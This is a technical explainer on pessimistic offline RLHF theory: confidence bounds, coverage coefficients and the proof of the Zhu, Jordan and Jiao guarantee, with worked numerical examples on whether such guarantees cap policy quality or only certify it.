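# What pessimistic RLHF guarantees limit: the policy that can be trained, or what can be proved about it

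## Learning a policy from a fixed set of human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements about which of two responses is better. Developers apply it to a model that has already learned to predict text, to steer the model towards responses that people want. Since 2023 theorists have proved guarantees for cautious versions of the method, which they call pessimistic. A typical guarantee is that the trained model will be nearly as good as any model that the comparison data cover well.

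If that guarantee sets a maximum on the trained model's quality, training of this kind cannot produce a model much better than the ones its data cover. If it sets a minimum, the trained model may be far better, though this does not follow from the theorem.

### Prompts, labels and the true reward

The theory treats a language model as a *policy*, a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses. To build a training set, developers sample two responses to each of many prompts from a starting model, the *reference policy*, and ask a person which response is better. Each record holds a prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) uses this setup, with every labelled response drawn from the reference policy.

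Learning is *offline* when it uses only a fixed dataset of this kind and collects no new labels. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, trace the interest in offline methods to settings such as medicine and teaching, where nobody can accurately simulate the people involved and trial and error could hurt them. With language models, the usual obstacle is the cost of collecting more human comparisons.

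People do not always pick the better response, so the theory needs a link between quality and labels. Most of the work uses the Bradley-Terry model, a model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response $a$ to a prompt $x$ has an unknown score, the *true reward* $r^\star(x,a)$, and that a labeller prefers $a$ to $b$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}},$$

where $\Delta = r^\star(x,a) - r^\star(x,b)$ is the gap between the two true rewards.

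If two responses have true rewards of 2 and 1, the gap is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, so the labeller picks the better response about 73% of the time. A gap of 3 would raise that to 95%. Rewards of 12 and 11 would give 73% again, because only the difference counts. Comparisons therefore can't fix the zero point of the reward scale, but this doesn't harm training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the expected labels nor the best policy.

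The *value* of a policy is its average true reward over prompts and responses:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\; a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r^\star(x,a)\,],$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution from which prompts come. If the two responses above were the only ones to a single prompt, a policy that chose between them by coin toss would have a value of 1.5, and a policy that gave the better response nine times in ten would have a value of 1.9.

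Theorems in this field compare the learned policy with a *comparator*, which can be any policy. The *suboptimality* is the comparator's value minus the learned policy's value. If the comparator is the coin toss and the learned policy is the second policy, the suboptimality is 1.5 − 1.9 = −0.4. The definition allows negative values, which mean that the learned policy is better than the comparator.

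### Fitting a reward and optimizing against it

The standard pipeline took shape in the early 2020s. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. A team of 40 contractors first wrote example responses, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked the models' outputs on about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used these rankings to train a *reward model*, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, and then used reinforcement learning to make the policy score well on it. Labellers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

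Fitting the reward model means finding the reward function that makes the recorded labels most probable under the Bradley-Terry formula. Training then adjusts the policy to maximize the predicted reward minus a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those it was trained on, and an unrestrained policy can move away from such responses or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

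Direct preference optimization (DPO) doesn't need a separate reward model, because the policy that solves the penalized problem determines the reward up to a constant for each prompt. DPO can therefore train the policy directly on the comparisons. It makes preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely, giving the most weight to pairs that the policy currently gets wrong.

The theorems cover the strictly offline case, in which all labels are collected before optimization begins. InstructGPT was not strictly offline. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can alternate between collecting comparisons and retraining, though most of their comparisons came from models that had only been trained to imitate the contractors.

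### Why a policy can score higher and get worse

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gave early evidence of a problem with the optimization step. It trained a series of policies, each optimized harder than the last against the same reward model, and asked labellers to compare their summaries with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse, until higher predicted reward went with lower human preference. This fall in true quality is called *overoptimization*.

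Human labels are too expensive to use for measuring the effect in detail, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and optimized policies against the smaller models. As optimization continued, the large model's score, which they treated as the true score, rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the small reward models were barely better than chance. Above that, more comparisons led to higher true scores and a smaller decline.

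Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, took the same approach with newer models and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. The best true score a policy reached before declining grew slowly, roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of that number, which increases by only about 40 per cent over the whole range. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a reward model as the labeller, so neither experiment shows how the curves would look with human labellers.

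Scarce labels cause overoptimization partly through luck. A response with a true reward of 1 wins 27 per cent of its comparisons against a response with a true reward of 2. If a hundred such weak responses are each compared once, about 27 will have a perfect record. If each is compared 25 times, fewer than one in a hundred will win the majority. A policy that maximizes predicted reward will favour the lucky responses, and a larger pool of responses contains more of them. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, constructed a problem with only four responses in which a policy that trusts the fitted reward does badly on average, whatever the size of the dataset.

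The other part is extrapolation, which Gao and colleagues illustrate with answer length. If longer answers are always better in the labelled data, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and the policy will then write answers longer than any the labellers saw. Huang and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary overfitting because the dataset does not contain the answers the policy ends up choosing, so it cannot be used to detect the mistake.

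They also ask whether the data holds too little information for any method to do better, or whether existing methods use that information poorly. Drawing on earlier theory, they lean towards the second explanation.

All of this concerns the gap between the learned reward and the reward behind the labels. Gao and colleagues point to another gap, between the labels and what people want, since a labeller may pick a response that only appears to complete the task. The theorems assume this second gap doesn't exist, because in them $r^\star$ both produces the labels and defines quality.

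### Pessimism and coverage

To remedy this, theorists propose accounting for how uncertain each estimate is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dataset gives the following estimates for three responses to one prompt. Labellers compared each response with a fourth, and rewards are measured relative to the fourth's.

| Response | Comparisons | Estimated reward | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
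| A | 2,000 | 1.0 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| B | 20 | 1.6 | 0.4 to 2.8 |
| C | 100 | 1.5 | 1.0 to 2.0 |

A policy based on the estimates alone chooses B. A pessimistic policy chooses the response with the highest *lower confidence bound*, the bottom of the range, which the true reward exceeds with high probability. Here it chooses C, whose bound is 1.0, against 0.9 for A and 0.4 for B. This prevents a bad choice if the true reward of B is 0.5, but loses reward if it is 2.5. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this loss as built in, since the policy avoids regions where the data provide little information, even if the true value there might be high.

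The pessimistic policy did not choose A, the response with by far the most data. Pessimism weighs each response's estimate against its uncertainty, so the policy can choose a response with less data if the evidence for it is good enough.

Nobody can list all of a large language model's possible responses and their ranges, so practical algorithms approximate. For example, *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) extracts several reward estimates from models trained on different parts of the data and scores each response by the lowest estimate. The ordinary penalty for moving away from the reference policy also restrains the trained policy, but Huang and colleagues show that in its usual form it is too weak to substitute for pessimism.

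*Coverage* describes how well the labelled data inform an estimate of a given policy's value. In the table, coverage is good for the policy that always answers with A and poor for the policy that always answers with B. A learner that picks the policy with the highest estimated value is safe only if the data cover every policy it might choose, because it could otherwise pick a poorly covered policy whose value is overestimated by chance. As Jiang and Xie explain, a pessimistic learner can compete with any comparator policy that the data cover, however thin the data are elsewhere. This weaker requirement, called *single-policy coverage*, is the main reason theorists favour pessimism for offline learning.

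### Ceiling or certificate

These results can be read as describing a *capability ceiling*, an upper limit on the value of the policy that training can produce. Huang and colleagues give this reading some encouragement when they write that matching any sufficiently covered policy is "effectively the best one can hope for in the purely offline setting". Critics of pessimism also come close to this reading. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026), which deals with offline reinforcement learning in general and not with language models, argues that penalizing uncertainty may prevent a learner from making full use of its model's ability to generalize.

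Aouad and colleagues prove an upper limit on the average improvement that any training method can get from a given number of comparisons. But their model assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent, so labels on some responses carry no information about the rest. A reward model that learns features shared by many responses works because rewards are not independent in this way.

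On the other reading, the results describe a *certification limit*, which is the highest value that anyone can prove for a policy from given data and assumptions. A policy's true value may exceed this limit, and the proof doesn't show by how much. Developers who want *beyond-human output*, meaning responses better than any that people could have written for the task, would need to change their data or training method if the results describe a ceiling. If the results describe a certification limit, the current data and method may already produce such output, and developers would lack only the evidence that they do.

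Much of the disagreement comes from confusing what a theorem guarantees, what an algorithm does and how good the resulting policy is. The table separates them. If all three ranges contain the true rewards, the chosen response is guaranteed to fall short of A by at most 0.2, the width of A's range. The algorithm chooses C and passes over B. The quality of the result is C's true reward, which could be as high as 2.0, or 0.9 above A's highest possible reward. In that case the guarantee would still hold, but it would greatly understate how good the result is.

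B shows why the ceiling reading seems plausible. If B's true reward is 2.5, the pessimistic policy is worse than it could have been. But the selection rule causes that shortfall. A less pessimistic rule would have chosen B from the same 2,120 comparisons, though with no assurance that B's reward was above 0.4.

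## Reading the guarantee and its proof

The guarantee for a pessimistic learner has a short proof, which also shows what part of the learned policy's quality remains unproved. An example with new invented numbers illustrates the proof. One prompt has three possible responses, with rewards between 0 and 1, and the labels give a confidence interval for each reward.

| Response | True reward | Confidence interval |
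|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.59 to 0.63 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.63 to 0.87 |
| C | 0.95 | 0 to 1 |

Labellers compared A very often, B less often and C never, so C's interval is the whole scale. The learner has the intervals but not the true rewards. A pessimistic learner picks B, because B's interval has the highest lower end, 0.63.

### Three differences

Let $J^-(\pi)$ be the lower confidence bound on a policy's value, and let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest lower bound. For any comparator $\pi$,

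$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) = [J(\pi) - J^-(\pi)] + [J^-(\pi) - J^-(\hat\pi)] - [J(\hat\pi) - J^-(\hat\pi)].$$

This holds for any numbers because the lower bounds cancel. A policy's *margin* is its value minus its lower bound. The right-hand side is the comparator's margin, plus the difference between the two lower bounds, minus the learned policy's margin.

The difference between the lower bounds is zero or negative, because no policy has a higher lower bound than $\hat\pi$. The learned policy's margin is never negative if the lower bounds are valid, and the equation subtracts it. Deleting both can therefore only make the right-hand side larger, which leaves

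$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi) - J^-(\pi).$$

This inequality is the guarantee. *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using $\ell_p$ Confidence Sets* (2022) derives it the same way, and Jiang and Xie derive it in two lines for the case where a learner chooses among a few options.

Each policy in the example always gives the same response, so its value is that response's true reward. With B as the learned policy, the terms are:

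| Comparator | Comparator's margin (the bound) | Difference in lower bounds | B's margin | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | −0.04 | 0.17 | −0.20 |
| B | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
| C | 0.95 | −0.63 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

Rearranging the inequality gives $J(\hat\pi) \ge J^-(\pi)$, so the learned policy is worth at least the lower bound of any comparator. Using A as the comparator guarantees a value of 0.59. The strongest guarantee comes from using the learned policy as its own comparator, which gives B's lower bound of 0.63. B's true reward is 0.80, so the policy is 0.17 better than the guarantee proves. The best response has a reward of 0.95, so pessimism also led the policy to miss 0.15 of achievable reward.

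A developer can compute only one of the two deleted terms, the difference in lower bounds, because it involves no true rewards. The developer can then use it to sharpen the guarantee. In the example, A is worth at most 0.63 and B at least 0.63, so the intervals prove that B is no worse than A. The other term, B's margin, depends on B's true reward, so a developer can't compute it from the same intervals and would need more labels on B to narrow it down.

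The comparator's margin is also unknown, but it can't exceed the width of the comparator's interval. A's interval is 0.04 wide, so a developer who looked only at the guarantee would conclude that the learned policy is at most 0.04 worse than A, when it is 0.20 better.

### Why the guarantee sets no maximum

Suppose the labels stay the same but B's true reward is 0.87 instead of 0.80. B's margin then grows from 0.17 to 0.24, while the bounds for the other comparators and the guaranteed value of 0.63 do not change. A higher value for the learned policy would not contradict any step of the proof.

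If B's interval is valid, B's true reward can't exceed the interval's upper end, 0.87. This limit comes from the labels on B, applies only to B, and isn't used in the proof. An optimistic rule, which picks the response with the highest upper end, would pick C from the same labels and get 0.95. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* explains that optimism suits online learning, where a learner that tries C soon collects data on it, but not offline learning, where the learner can't find out whether C was a mistake.

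The same equation explains why a learner can choose a bad policy when it uses its best estimates instead of lower bounds. The learner still picks the policy with the highest number, so the difference between the two numbers is still zero or negative. But the learned policy's margin can now be negative, because the policy with the highest estimate is often one whose value was overestimated by chance, and subtracting a negative margin adds to the loss.

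Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this part of the loss "spurious correlation", because the same data determine both the choice of policy and the error in its estimate. They call the comparator's part "intrinsic uncertainty". Their algorithm is for problems with many successive decisions, and it lowers each estimate by a penalty at least as large as the possible error. The spurious-correlation term then becomes zero or negative, and they leave it out of the bound, which they describe as eliminating the term. In the example the term is −0.17, so the bound omits 0.17 of B's reward.

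Jin and colleagues also describe the learned policy as the "best effort" that the dataset allows, adding that "no other policies can do better". This claim rests on a worst-case result for a class of problems, which their algorithm matches up to factors that depend on the number of features and decision steps. Another policy can do better on a particular problem, as C does here, so the claim is not the capability ceiling it sounds like.

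### The method of Zhu, Jordan and Jiao

Zhu and colleagues apply this argument to human comparisons. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the prompt and response, $r^\star(x,a) = \theta^{\star\top}\phi(x,a)$, where the weights $\theta^\star$ are unknown. For a language model, developers usually obtain the features $\phi$ by removing the network's last layer.

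The method first fits the weights to the labels in the ordinary way, which gives an estimate $\hat\theta$. It then forms a *confidence set* $\Theta$ of all permitted weights that are close enough to $\hat\theta$:

$$\|\theta - \hat\theta\|_{\Sigma + \lambda I} \le f, \qquad f = C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n} + \lambda B^2}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of comparisons, $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure, $B$ is the maximum length of the weight vector, $\lambda$ is a small positive number and $C$ is an unspecified constant. The matrix $\Sigma$ records how the features of the two responses in each comparison differed, which makes the set narrower in directions where they differed more often. $\gamma$ shrinks exponentially as the possible gap in rewards grows, because when one response is far better, nearly every labeller picks it and the labels carry little information about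 the size of the gap.

The third step gives every policy its lowest value over the confidence set. Writing $\bar\phi_\pi$ for the average features of a policy's responses, this pessimistic value is

$$J^-(\pi) = \min_{\theta \in \Theta} \theta^\top(\bar\phi_\pi - v) = \hat\theta^\top(\bar\phi_\pi - v) - f\,\big\|(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1/2}(\bar\phi_\pi - v)\big\|_2.$$

The first term is the estimated value and the second is a penalty for uncertainty. The method returns the policy that maximizes the difference. It looks for one set of weights that is bad for the policy as a whole, which is less severe than assuming the worst separately for each response.

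The *reference vector* $v$ is included because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two responses whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives information only about the second weight, because the first counts equally for both. With $v = 0$, the penalty on the first response includes the uncertainty about the first weight and grows without limit as $\lambda$ approaches zero. With $v = (1, 0)$, the shared feature cancels and the factor that multiplies $f$ is at most 1. They suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as $v$. The pessimistic value is therefore a lower bound on how much better a policy is than this reference point, not on the policy's value itself.

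Their Theorem 3.2 states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and up to a constant factor,

$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \le f\,\big\|(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1/2}(\bar\phi_{\pi^\star} - v)\big\|_2,$$

where $\pi^\star$ is the optimal policy. If the second factor stays the same and $\lambda$ is negligible, four times as many comparisons halve the bound.

The proof splits the loss into the same three differences. A separate lemma shows that the true weights lie in the confidence set with probability at least $1-\delta$. When they do, the minimum over the set can't exceed the value under the true weights, so the lower bounds hold for all policies at once and the proof can drop the learned policy's margin. Only the comparator's margin remains. The true weights and the worst-case weights are each within distance $f$ of $\hat\theta$, so this margin is at most twice the penalty on the comparator.

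The right-hand side of the theorem contains the comparator's features and the data. The learned policy doesn't appear in it, so the bound is the same whether that policy is barely acceptable or excellent.

Zhu and colleagues remark that the guarantee also holds if any other reference policy replaces $\pi^\star$ on both sides. This is because the proof requires only that the learned policy's lower bound be at least as high as the comparator's, which is true for every comparator, whether or not it is optimal. Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee of the same kind for χPO, their modified version of DPO.

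Theorists can't always swap comparators so easily. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) studies sequential decision problems in which the learner's models can represent the value of acting optimally, but perhaps not the value of following other policies. In this setting, competing with an arbitrary comparator is fundamentally harder than competing with the optimal policy.

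### A case where the fitted reward fails

In Theorem 3.9, Zhu and colleagues describe the four-response problem in which trusting the fitted reward does badly. The true weights are −1, 0.1 and 0.9.

| Response | Features | True reward | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | $n-1$ with $a_2$ |
| $a_2$ | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | $n-1$ with $a_1$, one with $a_3$ |
| $a_3$ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | one with $a_2$ |
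| $a_4$ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | none |

Only the comparison between $a_2$ and $a_3$ gives information about the first weight, and the data contain one such comparison, however large $n$ is. The labeller prefers the worse response, $a_2$, with probability about 27%. When that happens, the fitted first weight is positive although the true one is −1, so $a_1$ and $a_2$ look better than $a_4$ and $a_3$. A learner that relies on the fit picks $a_1$ or $a_2$ and loses at least 1 compared with $a_4$, the best response.

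The proof multiplies this loss by 0.26 for the misleading label and by 0.5 for the chance that the other comparisons come out roughly as expected. The result is 0.13, so the average loss is above 0.1. The theorem covers every $n$ above one, though the printed proof works through the case of more than 500 comparisons.

Pessimism handles the same data well. With $v = 0$, the penalty on $a_1$ and $a_2$ doesn't shrink as $n$ grows, because it depends on that single comparison. The penalty on $a_4$ does shrink. No labeller saw $a_4$, but its one active feature is exactly what distinguishes $a_1$ from $a_2$, and the data contain $n-1$ comparisons of those two. Zhu and colleagues prove that the pessimistic policy's loss is at most a constant times $\log(1/\delta)/\sqrt{n}$. So in this problem pessimism finds the best response even though the data don't include it, because under the assumption about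 features, comparisons of other responses provide information about this one.

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) show in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* that luck causes a similar failure when the learner observes rewards directly. They prove that picking the option with the highest average observed reward can lose almost 0.3 in reward on some problems, even when more than 90% of the data come from the best option.

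These results show that a learner without pessimism can fail, but not how often it does. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves an offline guarantee for a policy that uses the plain estimates, under its own coverage condition and without assuming that a reward underlies the preferences. According to the paper, such a policy also takes less computation than a pessimistic one. A developer who skips pessimism may therefore still have a guarantee, and may get a good policy even where no guarantee applies.

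### When suboptimality is negative

In the paper by Zhu and colleagues, suboptimality compares the learned policy with the optimal one, so it can't be negative. The word becomes misleading when the comparison is with another policy. In the example, B's suboptimality relative to A is −0.20, so B is better, but the guarantee that it is at most 0.01 sounds as if B were slightly worse.

Some theorems replace negative values with zero. Rashidinejad and colleagues state their result for arbitrary comparators in terms of $\max\{0, r(a) - r(\hat a)\}$, where $a$ is the comparator's choice and $\hat a$ the learner's, so a gap of −0.20 counts as zero. They have a good reason, since their result is an average over possible datasets, and large gains on some datasets could otherwise cancel out losses on others. But readers can't tell from such a result whether the learned policy matches the comparator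 or is far better.

Other methods guarantee that the gap is never positive for a chosen comparator. *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) searches for the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over the policy that generated the data. The data-generating policy's improvement over itself is zero, so the largest worst-case improvement is at least zero, and the true improvement is at least as large. *ARMOR* (2022) proves a similar result for any baseline policy that a developer wants to improve on. Neither result sets an upper limit on the improvement. According to the actor-critic paper, the learned policy should significantly outperform the data-generating policy if the data support a policy that does so.

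When the comparator is the true optimum, the gap can't be negative, but it can still be much smaller than the bound. B's true gap to C is 0.15, while the bound is 0.95. The bound is large because nobody labelled C, and the missing labels don't affect how good B is. If C's true reward were 0.80, the gap would be zero and the bound would still be 0.80.

Reading one term in an analysis as a minimum loss is a related mistake, and *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a counterexample. In the example, one action is worth 0.8 and the other 0.4. A pessimistic learner that knows the true rewards, but has an imperfect model of how its environment responds to actions, picks the worse action and loses 0.4. A learner that must also estimate the rewards can pick the better action and lose nothing, despite having less information, because its two errors can offset each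 other.

### What keeps the intervals valid

The guarantee holds only if the learned policy's margin is not negative, which requires valid lower bounds. If B's true reward were 0.50, below its interval, the learner would still pick B and lose 0.10 compared with A, ten times the bound of 0.01.

Jiang and Xie distinguish valid lower bounds from tight ones. The bounds must be valid for every policy the learner might choose, but tight only for the comparator. The interval for C is valid but uninformative, and this does not weaken the guarantee relative to A.

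For the method of Zhu and colleagues, valid bounds require the following:

- **Labels that follow the Bradley-Terry formula.** Each label must be an independent draw with the probability that the formula gives. If labellers tend to prefer answers that merely look complete, more labels make the intervals narrower around what labellers like. Newer work keeps this assumption. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) weakens the coverage condition common in preference-based analyses, but its guarantee still relies on the same preference model and on a limited range of total rewards.
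- **A reward that the features can express.** Zhu and colleagues keep the features fixed and learn only the weights, whereas OpenAI also trained the features for InstructGPT. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, study numerical ratings in which each prompt shifts all its ratings by an amount that the model may be unable to represent. Their error bound for fitting the raw ratings includes a term that more data doesn't remove, while fitting the differences between ratings removes it. An interval that ignores an error of this kind may be too narrow, however many labels there are.
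- **Known limits on the features and weights.** The size of the confidence set depends on both limits. A developer who sets them too low gets a set that may exclude the true weights.
- **The right prompts.** The method averages a policy's features over prompts, and these must come from the distribution on which people will judge the policy.
- **Validity for all policies at once.** The learner chooses a policy after using the labels, so separate 95% intervals are not enough. Among a thousand such intervals, about 25 would have a lower end above the true value, and pessimism would favour exactly those. Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem with a single confidence set for the weights. Rashidinejad and colleagues instead widen every interval according to the number of options. With their formula and a failure chance of 5%, the penalty on an option with 100 observations is about 0.15 if there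 are three options and 0.23 if there are a thousand.

The proof also assumes that the learner finds the policy with the highest lower bound. If the search falls short by some amount, the suboptimality bound grows by the same amount.

Large language models don't meet several of these conditions, and developers have to approximate the method when the reward model is a neural network. One common approximation computes the penalty from the network's last-layer features, but Jiang and Xie note that this breaks the theoretical guarantee. In the example, a developer who used this approximation could no longer prove that the learned policy is worth at least 0.63, even if the policy still answered with B and was worth 0.80.

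## Working out which policies the data cover

A guarantee relative to a comparator is only as useful as the lower bound on that comparator's value, and coverage determines how tight the bound can be. Data can cover a response that no labeller saw, and they can cover a policy that is much better than everyone who contributed to them.

### Density ratios

The simplest measure divides the probability that the comparator gives a response by the probability that the reference policy gives it. The *largest density ratio* is the highest value that this reaches:

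$$C^\pi_\infty = \max_{x,a} \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid x)}.$$

Suppose the reference policy answers a prompt with A 999 times in 1,000 and with B once, while the comparator answers with B one time in 20. The ratio for B is 0.05 / 0.001 = 50. If the comparator ever gives a response that the reference policy never gives, the ratio is infinite.

The maximum can exaggerate the difficulty, because this comparator seldom answers with B. Huang and colleagues instead use the average ratio over the comparator's own responses,

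$$C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid x)}\right],$$

which here is 0.05 × 50 + 0.95 × 0.95, or about 3.4. It is 1 for the reference policy itself and never exceeds the largest ratio.

This average limits how much a reward model's error can grow from one policy to another. Fitting makes the model accurate, on average, on the reference policy's responses, and we let $\varepsilon$ be its root-mean-square error on them. The model's average error on the comparator's responses equals the average, over the reference policy's responses, of the error times the density ratio. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is at most $\sqrt{C^\pi}\,\varepsilon$. If $C^\pi$ is 3.4, the bound is about 1.84 times $\varepsilon$.

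The guarantee for their method χPO therefore has the form

$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \le K \sqrt{\frac{C^\pi \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training can choose among and $K$ grows exponentially with the range of rewards. A comparator with twice the $C^\pi$ needs twice as many comparisons for the same bound. This holds if the developer tunes the strength of the penalty to the comparator. With a setting that ignores the comparator, the bound grows with $C^\pi$ instead of its square root, and twice the $C^\pi$ needs four times as many comparisons.

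$C^\pi$ does not depend on which responses the dataset happens to contain. A dataset of 10,000 comparisons may hold two responses to each of 10,000 prompts, and people will use the trained model on other prompts. The labels are informative about those prompts because of the assumption that training chooses from a limited class of policies that contains a suitable one. If the class allowed an unrelated reward for every prompt-response pair, $\log|\Pi|$ would grow in proportion to the number of pairs, and the bound would be useless for language.

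Density ratios can become very large for long responses. Jiang and Xie explain that the ratios multiply over the steps of a task, and they also multiply over the tokens in a response. If a comparator makes every token of a 500-token response just 1% more likely, the whole response becomes about 145 times more likely.

The largest ratio also limits how much a comparator can improve on the reference policy. If the largest ratio is 2, the best possible comparator gives only the better half of the reference policy's responses to each prompt, and if it is 100, only the best hundredth. A covered policy's potential quality therefore depends on the best responses the reference policy sometimes gives, which may be much better than its average response.

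### A covered policy that beats both writers

Suppose two writers each supply half of the labelled responses. Half the prompts are legal questions and half are medical ones.

| Policy | Legal prompts | Medical prompts | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Writer 2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Reference policy (the two mixed equally) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The better writer on each prompt | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

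The policy in the last row gives Writer 1's responses to legal prompts and Writer 2's to medical prompts. If the writers never produce the same response, the reference policy gives each of these responses half as often, so the density ratio is always 2. Getting the same bound for this policy takes only twice as many comparisons as for a comparator that copies the data. The labels also help to tell the writers apart, because half of the pairs contain one response from each. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, labellers pick the better response about 65% of the time when the reward gap is 0.6.

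The data thus cover a policy that is 0.3 better than either writer. With ten specialists, each best on a tenth of the prompts, the ratio would be 10.

People wrote every response this policy gives, however, so it produces no beyond-human output. Density ratios can cover such output only if the reference policy sometimes produces it. A language model might do so even if its average response is mediocre. If one in a hundred of its responses to each prompt is beyond-human, a comparator that gives only those responses has a density ratio of 100.

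### A covered response that nobody labelled

The data can cover responses that the reference policy never gives if the reward depends on shared features, as with $a_4$ in the four-response problem. Zhu and colleagues measure this coverage with the norm that multiplies $f$ in their guarantee, $\|(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1/2}(\bar\phi_\pi - v)\|_2$. The norm is small only if the two responses in labelled pairs often differ in the features that set the comparator apart from the reference vector $v$. It can be small even if no labelled response resembles the comparator's as a whole.

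In a simple example, the reward is linear in two features, such as a correct calculation and a clear explanation, with true weights of 0.5 and 0.4. Half of the comparisons compare a response with features (1, 0) to one with (0, 0), and the other half compare (0, 1) to (0, 0). The matrix $\Sigma$ is then diagonal, with both diagonal entries equal to 0.5. With $v$ = (0, 0), which appears in every comparison, and a negligible $\lambda$, the norm is $\sqrt{2}$ times the length of the feature vector. The lower bounds below assume $f$ = 0.1 and estimated weights equal to the true ones.

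| Features | Labelled? | True reward | Coverage norm | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | Yes | 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.36 |
| (0, 1) | Yes | 0.4 | 1.41 | 0.26 |
| (1, 1) | No | 0.9 | 2 | 0.70 |

A policy that always answers with (1, 1) has an infinite density ratio, but its norm is only 2. The guarantee needs twice as many comparisons for (1, 1) as for (1, 0). A pessimistic learner chooses (1, 1), whose lower bound of 0.70 is above the upper bound of 0.64 for (1, 0). So if the reward is linear, the comparisons are enough to prove that a response nobody labelled is better than every labelled one. About 2,500 comparisons would give an $f$ of 0.1 with 95% confidence, by the usual large-sample approximation.

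The norm of 2 has a simple meaning. If both estimated weights are 0.1 too high, the estimated gap in every labelled comparison is off by 0.1, while the estimate for (1, 1) is off by 0.2. No other combination of errors gives a ratio above 2. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into a general definition. Their coefficient is the largest ratio, over all candidate rewards, between the error on the comparator and the typical error on labelled pairs:

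$$\sup_{r}\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi,\, b \sim \mu}\,[\Delta^\star(a,b) - \Delta_r(a,b)]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{labelled pairs}}\,[(\Delta^\star(a,b) - \Delta_r(a,b))^2]}}.$$

Here $\Delta^\star$ is the true gap in reward, $\Delta_r$ is the gap under the candidate $r$, and $\mu$ is a reference distribution that plays the role of $v$. A negative value counts as zero. If every conceivable reward is a candidate, the coefficient can be as large as the square root of the largest density ratio. For linear rewards, it is at most the norm used by Zhu and colleagues. If a developer can rule out more possible rewards in advance, the same labels cover more policies.

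The coverage needed also depends on whether the learner is greedy, meaning it trusts the reward estimates, or pessimistic. Lee and colleagues note that one bound on the error in estimated reward differences leads to a bound on the loss of either kind of policy. In the analysis by Huang and colleagues, the bound for a greedy learner contains the coverage coefficient of the learned policy as well as the comparator's, so single-policy coverage isn't enough for it. This makes little difference in the two-feature example, since none of the four responses has a norm above 2.

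### When the features interact

Now suppose the two features interfere, perhaps because a detailed calculation makes the explanation hard to follow. A response with both loses 0.6, so (1, 1) has a true reward of 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.3.

The labels have the same probabilities as before, because no labelled response has both features. The learner therefore gets the same estimates and chooses (1, 1), with an apparent lower bound of 0.70, even though (1, 1) is worse than both (1, 0) and (0, 1). The guarantee fails because its assumption of a linear reward is false. More comparisons of the same kind would only narrow the interval around the wrong value of 0.9.

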